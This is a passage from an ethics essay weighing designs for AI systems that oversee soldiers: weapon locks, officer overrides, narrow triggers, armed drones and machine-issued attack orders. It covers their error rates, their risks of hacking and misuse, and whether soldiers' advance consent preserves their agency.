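A delay can reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose that a wrongful stop causes 0.5 deaths on average if the lock is permanent, but only 0.05 if the soldier can fire after ten seconds. Suppose also that half of the unlawful engagements are honest mistakes, which soldiers correct when they look again. A permanent lock would save 95 people and cause 100 deaths, while the delay would save about 48 and cause 10. But a delay wouldn't stop soldiers who were killing civilians deliberately.

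Soldiers might instead appeal to an officer who can release the lock. If the officer releases nine out of ten wrongly locked weapons, and mistakenly releases one in ten of the others, only about 20 lawful engagements remain blocked. But squads have to wait for the answer, and the officer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the machine. An officer who receives 21 false alarms for every real one may also start releasing every lock out of habit.

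A narrower trigger, like the one Scholz and Galliott propose, would stop fewer lawful engagements but miss more unlawful ones. Suppose it catches only 40 percent of the unlawful engagements and stops 0.02 percent of the lawful ones.

| Design | Unlawful engagements stopped | Lawful engagements stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock with no appeal | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| Officer can release the lock | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |
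| Narrow trigger | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The results also depend heavily on where the army uses the lock. If half of a unit's engagements were unlawful, about 98 percent of the original lock's interventions would be correct. A machine that activated only after soldiers had fired repeatedly at apparently unarmed people, with nobody firing back, would intervene mainly in situations like My Lai, but too late to save the first victims.

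### Hacking and carelessness

Those error rates assume that nobody is trying to fool the machine. An enemy who knew that a red cross would stop a missile could paint one on an ammunition store. This would seriously violate the laws of war, but some forces would do it anyway. An enemy who broke into the software could do far more damage by locking an army's weapons all at once. A flaw in shared software can affect every unit that uses it, not just the one unit affected by an officer's mistaken order to halt.

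A cancel switch like the one in the F-16 would limit this danger, though it would also let determined killers cancel the lock. The army could record each use, but soldiers might then hesitate to cancel the lock when the machine was wrong, as they might with any log of refusals.

The lock could also make soldiers careless if they came to assume that any shot it allowed was lawful. If they would attempt 10 unlawful engagements without a lock, they would have to attempt 200 with one that catches 95 percent before 10 got through and the benefit was lost. With the narrow trigger, which misses 60 percent, about 17 attempts would be enough. An army that chose the narrow trigger for its accuracy would therefore have to take particular care that soldiers didn't assume a shot was lawful because the lock allowed it.

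### A halt by threat

A drone that threatened to shoot could stop things that a lock on a rifle can't, such as a grenade attack, and wouldn't require new hardware on every weapon. But the threat works only if soldiers believe it, and they will eventually stop believing it if the drone never fires.

An armed drone with the same error rates as the original lock would threaten about 200 squads that were acting lawfully. Suppose 5 percent of those squads kept firing because they were under attack and thought the enemy more dangerous than the drone. If the drone carried out its threats, it would fire on 10 lawful squads on its own side while stopping at most 9.5 unlawful engagements. Soldiers who knew of such cases would have good reason to shoot the drone down as soon as it appeared.

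Hugh Thompson's example gives little support to such a machine, because he saw the killing himself and could answer for his decision. An army might let a human officer with a live view of a massacre threaten the soldiers through a drone's loudspeaker. The officer would then be the one compelling them, and the officer's evidence would matter more than the drone's error rate.

A government could also use an armed overseer, meant to shoot soldiers who attack villagers, to shoot those who retreat or refuse to attack. Probasco and Jang suggest that senior leaders in Russia and China might turn to technical systems because they don't trust the skill or judgment of the soldiers below them. A lock that can only stop a weapon from firing is harder to misuse, although a government could still use it to disarm troops it considered disloyal.

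### An order to attack

A machine might detect a threat sooner than any officer, and a squad that acts immediately on its warning of a real ambush may survive. That is a reason to give soldiers fast, accurate warnings. It is a reason to let the machine compel them to attack only if soldiers often ignore good warnings and die as a result, and automation bias suggests that they may be more likely to accept bad ones.

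Wrongly compelling an attack is also worse than wrongly blocking one with a lock. A wrongful block exposes soldiers to a danger someone else created, while a wrongful order to attack creates a new danger and may lead soldiers to kill innocent people. Hackers who took over the system could turn the army's soldiers against civilians or one another.

The worry about treating people as instruments is also strongest when a machine orders a soldier to attack. A locked rifle stops a soldier from doing what he wants, but an order to attack uses his body and skill to do what the machine has selected. Sparrow and Henschke are right that a human officer does this too, but the officer can hear a sergeant's objection, explain the order and face a court-martial for giving it. A machine could perhaps process objections and generate explanations, but the army would still need a person who could be punished.

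A human commander could set the goal and approve each attack while the machine works out who should move where. Sparrow and Henschke note that a team may look like a minotaur (a machine directing humans) from inside a squad and like a centaur (a human directing machines) from headquarters. The commander's approval settles who is responsible only if the commander can really refuse the plan. The soldiers below still have no more choice than before, so they need a way to reach the commander and say that the order is wrong.

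On these arguments, an army could justify a narrow block on a soldier's actions that can be lifted quickly, but not a machine with its own authority to shoot disobedient soldiers or compel them to attack. Better accuracy would weaken the objection about errors, but the machine could still be hacked, and soldiers would still not know whom to hold to account.

### Consent to an overseer

Probasco and Jang ask whether a soldier who agrees to deploy with an AI overseer has exercised his agency by agreeing. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later plea to be released. He freely decides to be tied up, but when he begs to be untied, the crew follow that earlier decision and overrule his current one.

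A soldier's consent in advance may make it legitimate to block his shot, and it expresses a choice he made when he was calm. But it doesn't mean that he is still deciding when the rifle locks. An army that says its soldiers "kept their agency" because they signed a form is confusing permission to restrict a choice with making that choice.

The scope of the agreement matters too. Many soldiers would probably agree in advance to a device that stopped them from shooting children, since they hope they would never want to do so. Hepworth and colleagues mention Kate Devitt's earlier idea of modeling instructions for autonomous systems on the advance directives patients write for their later medical care. A unit could write a similar directive listing when a machine may block its weapons and who can release them. Agreeing to attack whatever a machine selects is much more open-ended, because the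 soldier can't know in advance what the targets will be.

Consent means little unless soldiers know how often the machine is wrong and can turn down the deployment without punishment. Armies seldom offer that choice, and volunteers who change their minds usually can't just leave. Sparrow and Henschke's point about enlistment is weaker still for conscripts, who may never have agreed to serve.
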